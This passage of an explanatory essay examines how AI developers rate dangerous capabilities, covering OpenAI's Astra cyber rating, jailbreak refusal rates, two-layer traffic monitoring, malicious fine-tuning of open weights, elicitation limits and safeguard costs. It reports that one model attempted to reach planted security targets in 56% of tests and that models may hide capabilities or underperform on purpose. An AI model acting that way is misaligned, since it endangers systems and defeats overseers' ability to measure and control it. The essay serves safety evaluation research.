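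OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had been just below the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a later model across it. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the last and the tests have a margin of error of 5 points. No model would look clearly more dangerous than its predecessor, although ten such steps would add up to 30 points. A precautionary rating prevents a developer from using each inconclusive comparison as a reason to do nothing.

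The rating committed OpenAI to monitoring all of the agent's traffic in two layers. A fast classifier flags at least 95% of content related to biology. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, and staff could ban users who made them. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

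In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit NTI praises OpenAI for acting before it had proof. The online post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's security standard for High models is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company has met it. These views are compatible, because how well a cautious rating protects people depends on the safeguards that come with it.

### Astra crosses the line

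OpenAI later settled the question in one case involving cyber capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High. For models rated Critical, the next level up, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Waiting for certainty about whether Astra was Critical would therefore have meant developing it without those safeguards.

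A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

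Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two new flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system starting from an ordinary account.

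The declaration still involved judgement, because the definition's first condition refers to "many" well-protected systems and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. But those examples demonstrate the ability in question, whereas the biology ratings relied on plans, questions and expert opinion. Software testers can attack a real browser in isolation and see whether the attack works, but nobody can ethically test a biological weapon by releasing it.

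One confirmed case doesn't show how often a capability that developers "cannot rule out" turns out to be present, especially since the early results were already strong. But the decision let OpenAI start work early on safeguards that it soon considered necessary.

### How testers approximate a worst case

When a model refuses to help, testers learn little about how much it could help. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run many of their tests on "helpful-only" versions, which either were not trained to refuse harmful requests or have had their safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models with their safeguards switched off.

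This makes sense if an attacker might get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with known kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one request past the model's own refusals. Other filters would have to stop any requests the model didn't refuse.

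Testing without safeguards can also reveal what a model does on its own initiative. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The conditions were artificial, so these results don't show how often either model would attack something in normal use.

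Anyone can retrain a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are released, which makes a stronger worst case relevant. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied this case by training OpenAI's gpt-oss, before its release, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking puzzles.

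The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High in both areas. Wallace and colleagues found that it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models, but they did not find a substantial advance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached High. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

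This is much better evidence than a test of the original model would have been, since it includes an obvious way to make the model more dangerous. But scoring below o3 leaves little margin in biology, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent as already on the cusp of High. The study is good evidence that the retrained model was weaker than o3, but not as good evidence that it was far below the threshold.

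Testers also have to decide what their imagined attacker knows. Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of unusual biology questions, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a real attacker could not easily tell which of the 30 answers was right. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked. A best-of-30 score would therefore be a more realistic worst case for hacking than for biology.

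### Why a failed test does not clear a model

Researchers call the attempt to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. Let S(m) be the model's score when testers use elicitation method m, which includes the prompts, tools, retraining and number of attempts. Since testers can try only some of the possible methods,

best score among methods tried ≤ best score among all methods

A model's measured score is a lower bound on the best score that somebody could get from it. Testers can raise the bound by trying more methods, but they cannot show that no better method exists. OpenAI says that different prompts, more retraining or longer runs could bring out abilities in ChatGPT agent that its testers did not see. The problem is worse for a model with public weights, because people can keep applying new methods to it for years.

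A developer who wants to clear a model therefore needs a margin between the model's score and the score that would be dangerous. Suppose that a score of 50 would be dangerous and that better elicitation has raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points. A new model that scores 20 is probably safe to clear, but one that scores 40 is not, because better elicitation could raise its score to 55.

The margin depends on the assumption that the model tried its best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limitations that cast doubt on this: models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often. If a model deliberately does badly, the gap between its measured and best scores could be large, and past gaps would be a poor guide to its size.

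A high score is not conclusive either. The inequality concerns test scores, and a score can exceed the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, ChatGPT agent could sometimes find answers on the internet without working them out. Even a score earned without looking up answers might overstate how useful a model is to someone doing laboratory work, if the test is a written one.

### What happened in a laboratory

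In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly tested how useful AI models were in practice to novices in a biology laboratory. Of the 153 participants, some could use models from mid-2025, and 5.2% of this group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without access.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with models making novices much less successful or nearly three times as successful. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on ordinary novices, but it does not show that the models had no effect.

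In the planning exercise, access to Opus 4 multiplied scores for written plans by about 2.5, while a model of the same period gave no visible advantage in completing the laboratory work. The tasks and participants were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that written tests can overstate practical help. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it was unsure how its results would translate to the real world, and that experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill mattered.

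The trial doesn't show that the precautionary ratings were mistaken. Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that they lacked the evidence to rule out a danger, and the trial appeared nine months after Opus 4. It also measured how a group of novices did overall, whereas the ratings were about the few people who might do the most harm. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought the real threat came from a resourceful novice willing to persist. A few such people could benefit greatly without changing a group's completion rate much.

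The laboratory trial cannot settle the question for later models either. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes another written exercise in which average scores rose from 0.27 without a model to as much as 0.68 with one. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Given the results of the laboratory trial, inferring a similar gain in practice from this written exercise would require more evidence.

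### The price of caution and the price of a miss

Safeguards cost money even when the model is harmless. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API will stop.

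False alarms can also make people less safe. If a filter stops a security engineer from finding a flaw, the flaw may stay open to attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can interrupt defensive work, and both companies plan to give vetted users fewer restrictions.

The other side is the harm from a danger that the company missed. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors chose these figures because certain frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk".

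The following calculation is purely illustrative. Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguards, L the damage from one attack, r the share of such attacks that the safeguards would prevent, and p the chance that the model would enable an attack this year without them. The safeguards are worth their cost if

p × r × L > C

Suppose a company spends $500 million a year running a model and monitoring adds 20%, so that C is $100 million. The table gives the smallest p at which monitoring pays for itself:

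| Damage from one attack | Monitoring prevents 80% | Monitoring prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.5% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 1.25% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.125% | 0.5% |

For an attack at the bottom of Casper's range, the probability would have to be substantial to justify the company's expense. For a pandemic that did $100 billion in damage, a probability of about one in 800 would be enough if the monitoring worked well. The right-hand column matters because an attacker may be able to switch to another model. Casper thinks most of the threat will come from open-weight models and poorly protected closed ones, so safeguards on an already well-protected model might prevent only a small share of attacks.

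The finding that a company "cannot rule out" a capability does not establish p, the probability of a successful attack this year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability and, if it does, a 1% chance that somebody uses it successfully this year. Then p is 0.3%. In the most severe case, monitoring is justified if p is at least 0.125% when monitoring prevents 80% of attacks, or at least 0.5% when it prevents 20%. A p of 0.3% meets only the first threshold. If a laboratory trial lowered the chance that the model has the capability to 10%, p would be 0.1%, just below the first threshold and far below the second.

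*Risk Report* comes closer to providing the numbers needed for such a comparison, at least for the risk that Anthropic's models have harmful aims of their own. Like the debate-based safety case, it divides the argument into separate claims, but it also grades them. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed, and it considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. Readers can dispute these grades more easily than a bare statement that the company has not ruled something out.

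The comparison also leaves out who is harmed by each kind of mistake. A false alarm harms the company and its users, while most of the victims of an attack would be other people, so a company that considers only its own losses will tend to choose too little caution. Irreversibility is another reason to require a larger safety margin before releasing weights. Anthropic can switch off a filter that proves unnecessary, but OpenAI can't recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded.

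### A proposal for a common rule

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to place the burden of proof on companies across the industry, which would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. A common rule could reduce that disadvantage, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce it.

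OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss, so the thresholds would rest in part on an average that can't reveal whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but if a company used those evaluations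 to show that its model was below a threshold, it would again have only a lower bound on what the model can do.
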